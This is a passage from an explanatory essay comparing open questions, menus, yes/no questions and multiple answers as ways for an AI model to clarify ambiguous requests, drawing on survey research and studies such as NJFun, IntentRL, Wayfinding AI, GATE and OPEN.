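An assistant that asks an open question, restates the answer and waits for a "yes" has used both forms. Some researchers recommend this kind of mixture and give reasons for a particular order. Others would choose the form according to the situation. A more radical proposal is to answer the request immediately, in several versions if necessary, and let the user choose one or correct the answer.

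### Asking in one form and then the other

Survey researchers were already divided over open and closed questions in the 1940s. One camp relied on long "depth" interviews, and the other on standard questions that it could put to thousands of people and count. Colleagues invited the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld to settle the matter, and he argued in *The Controversy over Detailed Interviews* (1944) that a research programme needs both. He proposed that researchers begin with open interviews to learn what people have to say, then use the answers to write closed questions for large surveys. Detailed interviews were also useful at the end of a study, to find out why the closed answers had produced only weak correlations.

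An assistant could follow this order within one conversation. It would ask what the photos folder should look like, and the user might reply "I just need to find stuff for my tax return". The assistant could then use that reply to write a menu of options: one folder for all the receipts, one for each tax year, or one for each kind of expense. This takes an extra turn, but all the options are now about receipts.

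Lazarsfeld meant his interviews and questionnaires for different people, though, so the closer equivalent is a company that collects open answers from some users and uses them to write menus for the rest. Singer and Couper (2017), in *Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments*, recommend asking the open question to a random sample of the people the survey is about, because interviews with whoever is available may miss part of the range of answers. In their example, researchers planning a survey on abortion first ask "What kinds of actions would you include in a definition of abortion?" Some people may include contraception, which the researchers might not have thought to list.

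A company that asked only its own engineers what "tidy" means would probably hear about dates and duplicates, while a random sample of users might include a few who mention receipts. Asking users works for requests that many people make, such as slide decks or photo folders. For an unusual request, there are no earlier answers to draw on, so the model has to write the options itself.

Large surveys gradually stopped using open interviews because of the cost. In 1966 the survey researcher Howard Schuman suggested a cheaper way to combine the two forms. Everyone answers the closed questions first, and then, for each question, a random subsample explains their choice in their own words. Smith (1988), in *Random Probes of GSS Questions*, reports that each person in Schuman's original study explained their answers to 10 of the 200 questions, picked at random. About 50 explanations per question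 were enough to check whether people understood it as the researchers had intended.

Smith tried the method on the 1984 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Each person explained their answer to one of 25 questions, usually after a neutral prompt such as "Could you tell me a little more about that?" A research assistant then tried to guess the person's answer from the explanation alone. The guess was right 87% of the time, the same rate Schuman had found, and wrong 4% of the time. In another 6% of cases the explanation was too unclear for a guess, and in the remaining 3% the person gave no explanation.

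Accuracy varied widely between questions. The research assistant guessed correctly more than 95% of the time for some questions but only 55% of the time when people had placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. Many of them couldn't say why they had chosen their position. Probing a few people per question is therefore an easy way to find the questions that don't work.

Some explanations made sense only alongside the closed answer. One person who was afraid to walk alone at night said that the street was very quiet, with few people about. Another, who wasn't afraid, said that it was a very quiet neighbourhood. The researchers learned more from the answer and explanation together than they would have from either alone.

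Singer and Couper also discovered a misunderstanding through an open follow-up question. They asked people whether researchers could use data that an online survey records automatically, and explained that they never track anyone's browsing. Answers to the follow-up showed that many people were worried about someone tampering with their computer, a reason the researchers could only have guessed at from a "no" alone.

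An assistant could borrow Schuman's method by asking "What made you pick that?" after the user chooses "Remove duplicates". If the user answers "I've got forty pictures of the same sunset", the assistant learns that near-identical shots should go too, which the label left unclear. If it asked after every choice, the menu would no longer save the user effort. A company checking its menus could ask one user in fifty, chosen at random so that the results hold for the rest. An assistant helping one person should instead ask about the choice where a misunderstanding would do the most harm, which here is the deletion.

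A user who can explain a choice well may still have been influenced by the menu. Smith's respondents were defending an answer they had just given, and people can usually find a reason for a choice once they have made it. Lazarsfeld's order reduces this risk because the user speaks before seeing any options.

Schuman (2008), in *Method and Meaning in Polls and Surveys*, concludes that both forms can constrain what people say, and that combining them can produce closed questions that are manageable and probably valid. He adds that researchers have "often urged but infrequently done" this. The usual obstacle was the work of recording and coding the open answers. An assistant that reads text can now do this with very little effort, but answering still takes users as much time as before.

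### Letting the situation decide

*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) describes how researchers at AT&T had a phone system, NJFun, learn from real calls when to ask an open question. NJFun told callers about things to do in New Jersey, and it needed each caller's preferred type of activity, location and time of day.

NJFun could open a call with "How may I help you?" or with a directive prompt that asked the caller to name an activity. After a directive prompt, it could accept only the item it had asked about, or also anything else the caller volunteered. When it detected a possible answer, it could check ("Did you say you are interested in Lambertville?") or move on. Checking mattered because the speech recognition was poor. For example, when one caller asked for a historic site, NJFun asked whether they wanted to go to a zoo.

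The system summarized each moment of a call in seven features:

- whether it had greeted the caller
- which item it was working on
- how confident it was in what it had heard, or whether the caller had confirmed or denied it
- whether it had a value for the item
- how many times it had asked
- whether it had last listened for one item or for several
- whether it had had trouble earlier in the call

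Only 62 combinations of these features, or states, could occur. In 42 of them, NJFun had two reasonable actions to choose from, which makes 2<sup>42</sup>, or more than four trillion, possible policies. That is too many to test one by one, so NJFun chose between the two actions at random in each of the 42 states while 54 AT&T employees made 311 training calls. The callers worked through six set tasks, such as finding a winery near Lambertville that is open in the morning.

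A call earned a reward of +1 if NJFun searched its database for exactly the activity, place and time in the task, and −1 otherwise. The researchers then estimated the value Q of taking action *a* in state *s*:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

R is the expected immediate reward, which was zero until the end of the call. P is the share of training calls in which that action in that state led to a new state, s′. The value of a prompt is any immediate reward plus the value of the best action in each possible next state, weighted by how often that state followed. The researchers recalculated the values until they converged, and NJFun then took the higher-valued action in each state.

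NJFun learned to start with an open question and to be more directive if it had to ask again. If the first question didn't produce an activity, it fell back on a spoken menu, reading out nine activities, from amusement parks to zoos, and asking the caller to name one.

In 124 test calls by 21 new people, NJFun completed 64% of the tasks, up from 52% in the training calls. The improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), although it was significant on a measure that gave partial credit. Callers' own ratings hardly changed. On the last four tasks, when callers had some practice, completion rose from 46% to 69%. On the first two, it fell from 66% to 55%, a drop that could be due to chance. The tasks also differed, so practice may not be the whole explanation.

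The researchers also compared the learned policy with simple fixed rules, using the training calls that happened to follow each rule. The best of these rules was to always ask open questions and confirm the answers. It averaged a reward of 0.27, against 0.67 for the learned policy. The comparison favors the learned policy because the researchers had chosen it using those same calls. In the new test calls, the learned policy also averaged 0.27. Each rule matched 15 calls or fewer, so these averages are rough, but the NJFun results support starting with an open question more than they support an elaborate rule about when to switch.

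One reason for NJFun to ask directive questions was that short, predictable answers were easier to recognize, which doesn't apply to a chat assistant. Its callers were also told on a web page what to ask for, so the experiment can't show what would suit someone who is undecided.

Singh and colleagues expected the better form to depend on the speech recognizer, the users and the course of the conversation so far. If we add the advice for designers and librarians, the proposed conditions are roughly these:

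- An open question suits the start of a conversation, a user who knows the subject, and a gap that only the user can fill, such as what they need the result for.
- A menu suits a request with a few known readings, a user who is unfamiliar with the subject or unsure what the assistant can do, and a second attempt after an open question has failed.
- A yes/no question suits an assistant that is almost sure what the user means but is about to do something serious.

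These conditions are sensible, but most of them depend on things the assistant has to judge, such as whether the user knows the subject. NJFun had seven simple features and 311 calls to learn from, so its results don't show whether a language model can judge as well in an open-ended conversation. A model that judges poorly might do better with a fixed rule.

### Answering every reading at once

If a request could mean two things and both answers are short, the assistant can give both. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model to do this. In one of their examples, a user asks a film database to "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. Their model states each reading and puts the matching database query beneath it.

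The method, IntentRL, works in four steps:

1. The model receives a request along with its context, such as a passage of text or a description of a database.
2. It reasons in writing about the different things the user could mean.
3. It writes a reading and its answer, then another pair if there is one, up to a maximum of five. It can see the earlier pairs as it writes, which encourages it to come up with something different.
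4. During training, a program compares the model's answers with a list of correct ones, matching each answer to at most one on the list, and gives the model a reward.

If the request is ambiguous, the reward is recall, the share of the valid answers that the model found. A model that gives both film queries scores 1, and a model that gives only one scores ½. Adding a third, mistaken query doesn't lower the score. If the request is clear, the reward is precision, the share of the model's answers that are correct, so giving the right answer and two needless alternatives scores only ⅓.

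Nobody had to write out the readings for training, because the program scores only the answers. Saparina and Lapata showed the model three ambiguous requests for every clear one. Without this adjustment, clear requests dominated the training and the model mostly went back to giving one answer.

IntentRL was tested on three collections of ambiguous requests. Abg-CoQA contains questions asked mid-conversation about a passage, while Ambrosia and AmbiQT contain requests to databases. The model was not trained on AmbiQT, so its score there shows how well its training carries over to unfamiliar databases. The table gives full coverage, the percentage of ambiguous requests for which a model found every valid answer. All the models are versions of Qwen3, an open-weight family.

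| Method | Abg-CoQA | Ambrosia | AmbiQT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntentRL, small model | 61.0% | 74.1% | 49.1% |
| Same small model, with instructions only | 45.5% | 3.8% | 9.3% |
| Best much larger model, with instructions only | 50.4% | 18.3% | 38.2% |

The instructions asked for the same format and the same reasoning about what the user meant, so the difference came from the training. Two commercial models also did poorly on Ambrosia with these instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 16.0% at its highest reasoning setting, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.5%. Both companies have since released much stronger models, which may need less help.

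Repeated sampling is not a reliable way to find every valid answer to an ambiguous request. Saparina and Lapata gave the small model an ordinary prompt and collected ten separate answers to each ambiguous request in Ambrosia. The ten answers never included all the valid ones, because the model kept returning to the same reading. An assistant therefore can't assume that a request is clear just because its answers agree.

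Full coverage is a strict measure, since a user needs only the answer to the question they meant. If every valid reading is equally likely to be the user's, the average share of valid answers found is a fairer measure. That share was 78.1% on Abg-CoQA, 82.4% on Ambrosia and 66.9% on AmbiQT. Between about one in six and one in three users would therefore still not find their answer, and a menu made from the same readings would not help them either.

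Showing several answers also causes problems for users with clear requests. On the clear questions in Abg-CoQA, only 40.7% of IntentRL's answers were correct, mainly because it added unnecessary alternatives. On those in Ambrosia, 74.7% were correct. Saparina and Lapata accept this because they think giving too many plausible readings is better than silently choosing one wrong reading, especially where safety is at stake. Some of the alternatives are also redundant. In the film example, four of the model's five readings meant the same thing.

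The readings help people follow the answers. Three annotators judged whether the reading explained its answer in each of 172 pairs, and about nine in ten judgements were favourable. This matters most when the answer is a database query, which many users couldn't check without a plain description of what it does.

Saparina and Lapata also compared their method with asking an open question. A model wrote the question, a much larger model simulated the user by generating every reply it could, and the first model answered each reply. The best version of the open-question approach reached full coverage on 55.3% of the ambiguous requests in Abg-CoQA and 63.4% in Ambrosia, while showing the answers directly reached 61.0% and 74.1%.

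This is weak evidence against open questions, because nobody had trained the models to ask them and the simulated user sometimes failed to think of a valid reply. A real user only has to know what they want. In other cases, the question asked about the wrong part of the request, which could happen with real users too.

The comparison is more informative about how to prepare an open question. On Ambrosia, a model that asked without first listing the readings reached 8.4%. Given IntentRL's readings, the same model reached 59.5%, but the untrained model's own, poorer list lowered the result to 6.1%. An assistant should therefore work out the likely readings before asking an open question, even if it never shows them to the user.

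An open question can also be hard to answer when the user can't see the text the assistant is using. In an example from Abg-CoQA, a user who has asked about Bohemia's rule over Silesia then asks "What other state ruled it?", and the passage mentions several. Someone who hasn't read the passage would find it easier to choose from a list of states, with an explanation beside each, than to specify the state that ruled in the 14th century.

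Saparina and Lapata didn't study users' preferences and don't claim that people prefer their format. They think the best approach in practice is probably a hybrid, in which the assistant shows the possible readings as options, and the user can write a reply if none of them fits. Unlike in an ordinary menu, each option can come with its answer already worked out.

### A provisional answer beside the questions

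Some requests have a clear meaning but leave out facts needed for a good answer. A user who asks "Why do I keep getting headaches?", for example, may not think to mention relevant details. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested the Wayfinding AI, a chatbot for such questions. Its final version showed its best answer so far in one column and asked for missing details in another.

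The Google Research team reached this design through three rounds of interviews with 33 people in all, each of whom brought their own health question. The ten people in the first round tried one version that answered immediately and then asked questions, and another that asked questions for several turns before answering. Eight preferred to have the questions first. One said that it felt more like talking to a doctor.

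This result is evidence against answering first, but it comes from very few people, all of whom wanted to know what was causing their symptoms. The team went back to immediate answers because many users also wanted to know how to manage a condition, and it expected those requests to need less narrowing down.

In the second round, the chatbot now gave long answers with its questions in the middle or at the end, and only one person in ten answered any of them directly. Some people hadn't noticed the questions, and others didn't realize that the chatbot needed a reply. One person described the questions as "just questions for me to ask myself and to think about". Yet people liked the long answers, so cutting them was not an obvious solution.

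In the third round, the team put the questions in the main column and moved the answer to the side. Six people preferred this layout, and four preferred a single column with the answer above the questions. Everyone wanted the answer visible from the start rather than hidden behind a button.

The final study compared the Wayfinding AI with an ordinary chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each of 130 people discussed their own health question with both systems, for at least three minutes each, in random order and without knowing which was which. The Wayfinding AI asked specific clarifying questions in 88% of its first replies, while the ordinary chatbot asked no questions in 90% of its first replies.

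When people compared the two chatbots directly, they preferred the Wayfinding AI for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, how well it fitted their situation and how well it understood their goal. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which one they would use next time. But when they rated each chatbot separately, they were more satisfied with the Wayfinding AI's efficiency, so its questions evidently didn't annoy them much.

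Conversations about the cause of symptoms averaged 5.0 turns with the Wayfinding AI and 3.3 with the ordinary chatbot. Conversations about other health questions did not differ significantly in length. People spent more of their turns answering questions with the Wayfinding AI, whereas with the ordinary chatbot they tended to ask for more detail or change the subject.

The two chatbots differed in both behaviour and layout, so the study can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the two columns. Sayres and colleagues also measured what people thought of the conversations, not whether the health information was right. Because the ordinary chatbot rarely asked questions, the study is mainly evidence for asking them. It doesn't compare open questions with menus. Many of the questions that worked were narrow, such as "Have you had any recent infections, surgeries or injuries?"

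### When answering first goes wrong

An assistant can show two lists of films and let the user ignore one, but this approach doesn't work for actions such as deleting photos. If the film request had been "Delete horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", running both queries would have removed every horror film in the database, including those the user meant to keep. IntentRL's tests involve finding information, so its coverage figures don't show that answering first is safe for actions.

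The assistant can often answer with a preview instead. For the photos folder, it could outline the folders that each interpretation of the request would produce and say how many files it would delete, without changing anything. The user with the receipts wouldn't find their arrangement among the outlines, but they might prompt the user to mention it. A preview has to show the details that matter, though. "Removes 212 duplicates" doesn't show that 90 of them are slightly different pictures of a wedding. The assistant also can't fully preview some actions, such as sending an email, because nobody knows how the recipient will react.

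Showing several answers can take too much time and computing even when nothing is permanent. Three short answers take seconds to produce and read, but three versions of a forty-page report would waste computing time and leave the user with 120 pages to compare. Outlining each version or asking a single question would take less of both. For the same reason, Glean asks before it makes a presentation but not before it looks up a fact.

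Showing several answers also works less well when a request has many possible readings. Saparina and Lapata found that about 7% of the questions in AmbigQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, have more than five valid readings, and one has 41. They suggest a clarifying question may work better for requests that vague. "Help me plan my retirement" has no short list of answers, and any five plans would rest on guesses about the user's savings, age and health.

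Finally, a provisional answer may end the conversation too soon. Someone who sees a plausible explanation for their headaches may stop there and never answer the question that would have ruled it out. In the second round of the Wayfinding interviews, people who preferred the ordinary chatbot tended to stop after one or two turns. They were happy with its long answers but couldn't tell how a few more details would have changed them.

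## How much each kind of answer tells the assistant

Suppose an assistant has learned from many requests to tidy a photos folder how often people mean each thing. When a new user asks, it estimates a 0.40 chance that they want the photos sorted by date, a 0.25 chance that they want duplicates removed and a 0.15 chance that they want the files renamed. The remaining 0.20 covers everything it wouldn't think to list, such as making a folder for receipts. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every user wants exactly one thing and that there are four unlisted possibilities, each with a chance of 0.05.

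We can use these numbers to calculate how much the assistant could learn from each kind of question. How much it actually learns depends on what people do when none of the options is what they want, and on how clearly they answer an open question.

### Entropy and information gain

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the readings have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is:

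H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

For the photos request this comes to 2.30 bits: 0.53 from sorting by date, 0.50 from removing duplicates, 0.41 from renaming and 0.86 from the four unlisted readings together. Only a fifth of users want something unlisted, but they account for more than a third of the uncertainty, because they want several different things.

The information gain of a question is the expected fall in entropy after an answer:

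Information gain = H(before) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

The yes/no question "Shall I sort the photos by date?" has a 0.40 chance of a "yes", which leaves no uncertainty, and a 0.60 chance of a "no", which leaves 2.22 bits of uncertainty among the other six readings. The expected gain is 2.30 − 0.60 × 2.22, or 0.97 bits.

The table gives the same calculation for the other forms.

| Question | What users do | Information gain |
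|---|---|---|
| "Shall I sort the photos by date?" | Answer correctly | 0.97 bits |
| Menu of three, no write-in option | Pick at random if their reading is missing | 1.20 bits |
| Menu of three plus "Something else" | Always choose "Something else" when they need it | 1.90 bits |
| The same menu with a text field | Also type exactly what they want | 2.30 bits |
| Open question | Say exactly what they want | 2.30 bits |

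With ideal users, an open question and a menu with a write-in option are equally informative. A menu without a write-in option is much less informative, partly because the answers are less reliable. Almost a third of the clicks on "Rename the files" would come from people who wanted something else.

The assistant can learn more from a longer menu, but with diminishing returns. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, show that when all the possible solutions are equally likely, the best question with a given number of answers divides the solutions into equal groups. Such a question yields 1 bit with two answers, 2 bits with four and 3 bits with eight, so each extra bit requires a menu twice as long. The most informative question would list every solution, but they consider that neither natural nor user-friendly, and recommend a few answers that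 split the possibilities evenly. The four answers in the photos menu come close to an even split, yielding 1.90 of a possible 2 bits.

An even split is worth little if people can't answer the question reliably. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, illustrate this with the guessing game 20 Questions, in which a player tries to identify a famous person. They use an equivalent formula:

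Information gain = H(answers) − average H(answers, once the person is known)

In one example, the question "Is this person European?" has an answer entropy of 0.97 bits. Once the person is known, only 0.17 bits remain, so the gain is 0.80 bits. The question "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has an answer entropy of 0.89 bits, but 0.88 bits remain even once the person is known, so the gain is 0.01 bits.

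A clarifying question can fail in the same way. If the assistant asks "Would you like a simple folder or a detailed one?", users may split evenly between the two options. But people who want the duplicates removed could reasonably choose either, and so could people who want the files renamed. The assistant therefore learns almost nothing from the answer, even though the even split makes the question look useful.

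BED-LLM, a method proposed by Choudhury and colleagues, has a language model generate possible targets, write several candidate questions and ask the one with the highest estimated information gain. The researchers tested it in a guessing game in which a second language model answered yes/no questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified 45% of 100 animals when simply told to ask an informative question and 93% with BED-LLM. With 100 celebrities, it identified 86% using BED-LLM, but only 64% when it chose questions by the spread of their answers and ignored how reliably anyone could answer them. Because all the questions were yes/no, the improvement came entirely from what the model asked.

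BED-LLM can also ask about preferences, such as a person's taste in films, but only with multiple-choice questions. Choudhury and colleagues restricted it this way to simplify the calculation. A program can add up the probabilities of four listed answers, but people can word a free-text answer in countless ways, and a model's probabilities for long texts are a poor measure of its uncertainty. Research that relies on information gain therefore tends to use multiple-choice questions for computational reasons unrelated to users.

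### The chance of doing the right task

Bits are hard to interpret on their own, and users care more about whether the assistant does what they wanted. For a menu, the chance of that is:

1 − m(1 − w)

Here m is the share of users whose intended meaning is not among the listed options, and w is the share of those users who write in an answer. Only users who need the write-in option and don't use it get the wrong task.

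For an open question, the chance is:

r + (1 − r)p

Here r is the share of replies that resolve the ambiguity, and p is the chance that the assistant's best guess is right. If a reply is too vague to use, the assistant falls back on that guess.

In the photos example, m is 0.20, and p is 0.40 because the best guess is sorting by date. Suppose that 70% of open replies make the task clear and that half of the users who need the write-in option use it. The assistant then has a 0.90 chance of choosing the right task with the menu and a 0.82 chance with the open question. If only one in ten of the users who need the write-in option use it, the chance with the menu also drops to 0.82.

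The menu's advantage depends on the share of users who want something it doesn't list. The next table varies that share while keeping r at 0.7 and the three listed readings in the same proportions to one another, so the best guess becomes less likely as the share grows.

| Users whose reading is not on the menu | Menu, one in ten of them writes in | Menu, half of them write in | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
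| 10% | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 60% | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The open question hardly gets worse down the table, because it depends on the list only when a reply is vague. It improves quickly as more people reply clearly. If a fifth of readings are unlisted and half of the affected users write in their own answer, the open question does better than the menu once more than five in six replies make the user's meaning clear.

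These averages don't show which users get the wrong result. The menu fails only users who want something unusual, while the open question can fail anyone who replies vaguely and doesn't want the photos sorted by date. The user with the receipts gets the right result 70% of the time with the open question and 50% with the menu, even though the menu does better overall. When the two forms tie on average, that user's chances are 70% with the open question and 10% with the menu.

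Two of the assumptions favour the menu. The first is that every write-in is perfectly clear, while only 70% of open replies are, although both are typed text. If write-ins were no clearer than open replies, the menu's chance would fall from 0.90 to 0.87. The second is that a vague reply gives the assistant no information. But a reply like "I can never find anything in there" makes sorting or renaming more likely than removing duplicates, and the assistant can ask a second question.

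Other assumptions could matter more. The formulas assume that people choose the option they mean whenever it is listed, but people may misread its label or click another option in a hurry. The formulas also weight every mistake equally, so deleting a wedding picture counts the same as sorting by month instead of by year. They apply only to people who already know what they want.

Nobody has measured all three shares for real users of one assistant, but some studies give an idea of their range. In *Ask Before You Optimize*, Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that a model's three options all missed the answer in 132 of 1,129 menus, which puts m at 12%. The readings that IntentRL produced missed between about a sixth and a third of the valid answers. Survey respondents seldom use a write-in option, so w may be closer to one in ten than to half.

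Open replies may settle far fewer than 70% of cases if the question is poor. *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) tested models that ask a question before a long web search. A simulated user held a hidden intention and answered "unknown" if the intention didn't cover the point. When the models could ask only one question, the user answered "unknown" 60% to 70% of the time. If only 30% of replies settled the photos example, the open question would lead to the right task only 58% of the time.

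A multiple-choice question about the same irrelevant point would have failed too, though, so this is mainly a reason to ask better questions. In the same tests, asking more questions made the assistant less likely to learn nothing, but each question helped only if it covered a new point that the user could answer. A relevant reply can also be too short, like the bare "no" that Saparina and Lapata think an open-ended clarifying question may get.

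### GATE: learning people's preferences in five minutes

The best-known comparison with real people dates from 2023. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, interview people about their preferences. They called the approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. It came in three forms:

- **Open questions**, such as which online communities the person takes part in and what draws them there.
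- **Yes/no questions**, such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?"
- **Examples to label**, such as an invented article that the person would or wouldn't want to read.

The study had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which online articles people like, whether and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. Each person spent up to five minutes with one method on one subject. Each group had about 20 to 30 people. For comparison, some people described their preferences in writing without being asked any questions. For articles only, two further groups labelled real news stories from an existing collection.

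Everyone then judged a set of test items, such as whether they would read a particular article. GPT-4 read the person's answers and estimated the probability that they would say "yes" to each item. If it estimated 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said "yes" and 0.2 when they said "no". Li and colleagues recalculated the average score after each minute and measured its improvement over the score with no answers. They added up the improvement over the five minutes, so a method that raised the score early got more credit than one that reached the same score later.

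| Subject | Test items | Compared with asking nothing | Compared with the person's own written description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 16 | All three forms significantly better | Open and yes/no questions better |
| Stealing bread | 28 | All three forms significantly better | Open questions about equal; yes/no questions ahead, but with too few people to be sure |
| Email addresses | 54 | All three forms better, but only examples significantly | Open and yes/no questions better |

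In 2023, Li and colleagues emphasized the yes/no questions, which beat written descriptions on every subject. The conference version, published under the same title, emphasizes open questions instead. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) report that open questions matched the older methods on the subject of stealing bread and significantly outperformed them on the other two.

Neither version shows that open questions are better than yes/no questions. The researchers tested each form of GATE for significant differences from the older methods, but not from the other forms. The ranking also depends on the measure. When the researchers scored only how well GPT-4 separated "yes" items from "no" items, all the improvements shrank, especially those from open questions.

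People could also type any answer they liked to each question. One person answered GPT-4's question about whether it was ethical to steal bread for a starving child with "Yes bc its to help a child in need". Another, asked about articles on politics and current events, said that they tried to avoid politics but sometimes liked to read political articles. A yes/no button would have lost these reasons and exceptions. The yes/no questions in GATE were therefore closer to menus with a text field, and their success is only weak evidence of how well cards that accept only clicks would work.

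On a seven-point scale, people generally rated answering GPT-4's questions as less mentally demanding than writing a description, or about as demanding. Labelling examples and answering yes/no questions took the least effort. If a model gets about as much information from yes/no questions with free replies as from open questions, the yes/no questions are the better choice because they take less effort.

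Questions of any form help because people leave things out of their written descriptions. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted "user@domain.edu" in the test. People also overestimated how much they had covered. Those who described their taste in articles rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 on average, but only 3.9 after seeing the test items. Among those who described their views on stealing bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. An open question at the start of a task calls for a similar description, so the reply may leave out things the user would notice only on seeing the result.

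### Did GPT-4's questions change what people preferred?

Li and colleagues also checked whether talking to GPT-4 had shifted people's preferences. For each test item, they plotted the share of "yes" answers among people GPT-4 had questioned against the share among people who had written descriptions. The points lay around the line where the two shares are equal, so the researchers concluded that the questions had not shifted preferences.

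The test could easily have missed a shift. It compares group averages, so if a question made some people more interested in science articles and others less interested, the shares would stay the same. It also combines all three forms of GATE, so averaging would have shrunk a shift that only the yes/no questions caused.

The people in the comparison group had also just spent up to five minutes putting their preferences into words. If doing that helps form a preference, it could have affected both groups. A cleaner comparison would have included people who went straight to the test items. Finally, there were only 26 to 30 description-writers per subject, so each of their shares could be off by up to about 18 percentage points in either direction. The result is therefore evidence mainly against large shifts that push everyone the same way.

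### What a longer interview adds

GATE's open questions were about the subject of the test, which may matter more than the open format. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) measured how well a language model could predict people's choices with and without the transcript of an hour-long interview. In a group of 20 people, accuracy fell from 42.7% without the interview to 39.9% with the full transcript. In another group of 26, it rose from 36.5% to 40.2%. Summaries did no better than the full transcripts.

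The paper's explanation, given in its subtitle, is that interviews elicit "traits, not decision policies". Someone can talk for an hour about their work, family and values without revealing how they would choose between two particular options. For the photos folder, a long conversation about the user's holidays might still not settle whether near-identical shots count as duplicates.

Open answers don't necessarily tell an assistant more than multiple-choice answers. They usually contain more words and often more facts, but a fact adds to information gain only if it changes the odds of what the user wants. Librarians' neutral questions draw out such facts by asking how the person will use the result.

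### OPEN: choosing between two things

People may also find it easier to choose than to explain how they choose. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) presents a system built around this idea, called OPEN. Despite its name, the system asks people to choose between two options. It combines a language model with a statistical model of the person's taste.

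For news articles, GPT-4 first lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. The statistical model gives each feature a weight for how much this person likes it, and starts out uncertain about all ten weights. An article's score is the sum of the weights of its features. The chance that the person prefers article A to article B is then:

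P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(score of A − score of B)</sup>)

The chance is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if A is one point ahead. The formula allows for some inconsistency, so one surprising choice doesn't overturn everything the system has learned.

OPEN picks the question with the highest information gain from all those in which each option has two of the ten features. GPT-4 then puts the question into ordinary language, with an invented example of each option. After the person chooses, OPEN adjusts the weights and picks the next question.

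About 40 people tried each method for five minutes, then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of real New York Times articles. The comparison methods included open questions from GPT-4 and pairs that GPT-4 wrote without calculating their information gain. The score rewarded accuracy and speed, as in GATE.

When GPT-4 predicted people's choices from their answers, open questions did far better than pairs, including the pairs that OPEN had selected. The best result overall came from using OPEN's pairs with the statistical model, which couldn't be tested with open answers because it can't read free text.

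The same clicks were more useful to the statistical model than to GPT-4. The statistical model infers how much a person cares about each feature from a series of choices, which GPT-4 did poorly. GPT-4 was better suited to sentences such as "I only read about sport if it's tennis", which state the preference directly. An assistant that uses only a language model to interpret answers has the same limitation, though current models are much stronger and may have closed some of the gap.

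Handa and colleagues' test also favored OPEN, because the test consisted of choices between two articles, as did OPEN's questions. An assistant that has to produce something new, such as an arrangement of folders, needs information about more than the two options it generated.

Still, the study gives a good reason to use choices for trade-offs. Handa and colleagues asked people to rank the ten features, but the rankings predicted people's choices less well than the weights OPEN had learned from choices. Someone may be able to say that they care more about science than politics but not how much more, which a few well-chosen pairs can reveal. In the photos example, the user may want the folder to be simple but also want each trip to be easy to find. The assistant would probably learn more about how to balance the two by showing two sample layouts than by asking "How important is simplicity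 to you?"

People rated all the methods, including the open questions and the pairs, as about equally demanding. Their complaints about the open questions were about how well GPT-4 interviewed them. One person wrote that the chatbot ignored much of their input, "as though it had its own 'agenda'", and another that it kept repeating the same question. People thought the pairs that GPT-4 wrote by itself had covered their preferences well, but rated them much lower after seeing the test articles.

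### Tests in which software gives the answers

Recruiting people is expensive, so many comparisons use a program or a language model to give the answers. Kobalczyk and colleagues compared two kinds of question about an ambiguous programming task. A binary question gives an input and a proposed output and asks whether the output is right. A question they call open gives only the input and asks for the output. For a function that rounds numbers, the binary question might be "Should 2.5 become 3?" and the open question might be "What should 2.5 become?"

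The assistant could ask four questions about each of 48 tasks from two collections of coding problems. It then wrote 20 programs and was scored on the percentage that passed hidden tests. The open questions could lead to more accurate programs, as the theory predicts. If the answer to the binary question is "no", the assistant still doesn't know whether 2.5 should become 2 or stay as it is, whereas an answer to the open question would tell it which.

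A correct program supplied every answer, so the replies were always exact and took no effort. This means r, as defined above, was 1, and an open question can't do worse than a multiple-choice one when r is 1. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes answer wrongly or say "I don't know", and that open questions probably demand more thought from them. Their formula for choosing a question subtracts a penalty for answering from the information gain. But they gave every question the same penalty in the experiments, so the results can't show whether the extra information is worth the extra effort.

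These "open" questions were also very narrow. "What should 2.5 become?" has one short answer that everyone would phrase the same way. It is more like asking which year a photo is from than what the finished folder should look like.

Ge and colleagues ran a more recent comparison in operations research, which uses mathematics to plan things like deliveries and factory schedules. They took 100 complete planning problems and hid some of the facts that determine the mathematics, such as whether a courier has to return to the starting point. The assistant could ask a simulated user up to 20 questions before declaring itself ready. It either asked open questions or offered menus with three options and a write-in.

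The table shows how often each model asked about every important missing fact, and how many questions it asked on average.

| Model | Success with open questions | Success with menus | Open questions asked | Menu questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.2% | 50.6% | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 49.1% | 43.4% | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.8% | 44.9% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 58.3% | 3.5 | 2.9 |

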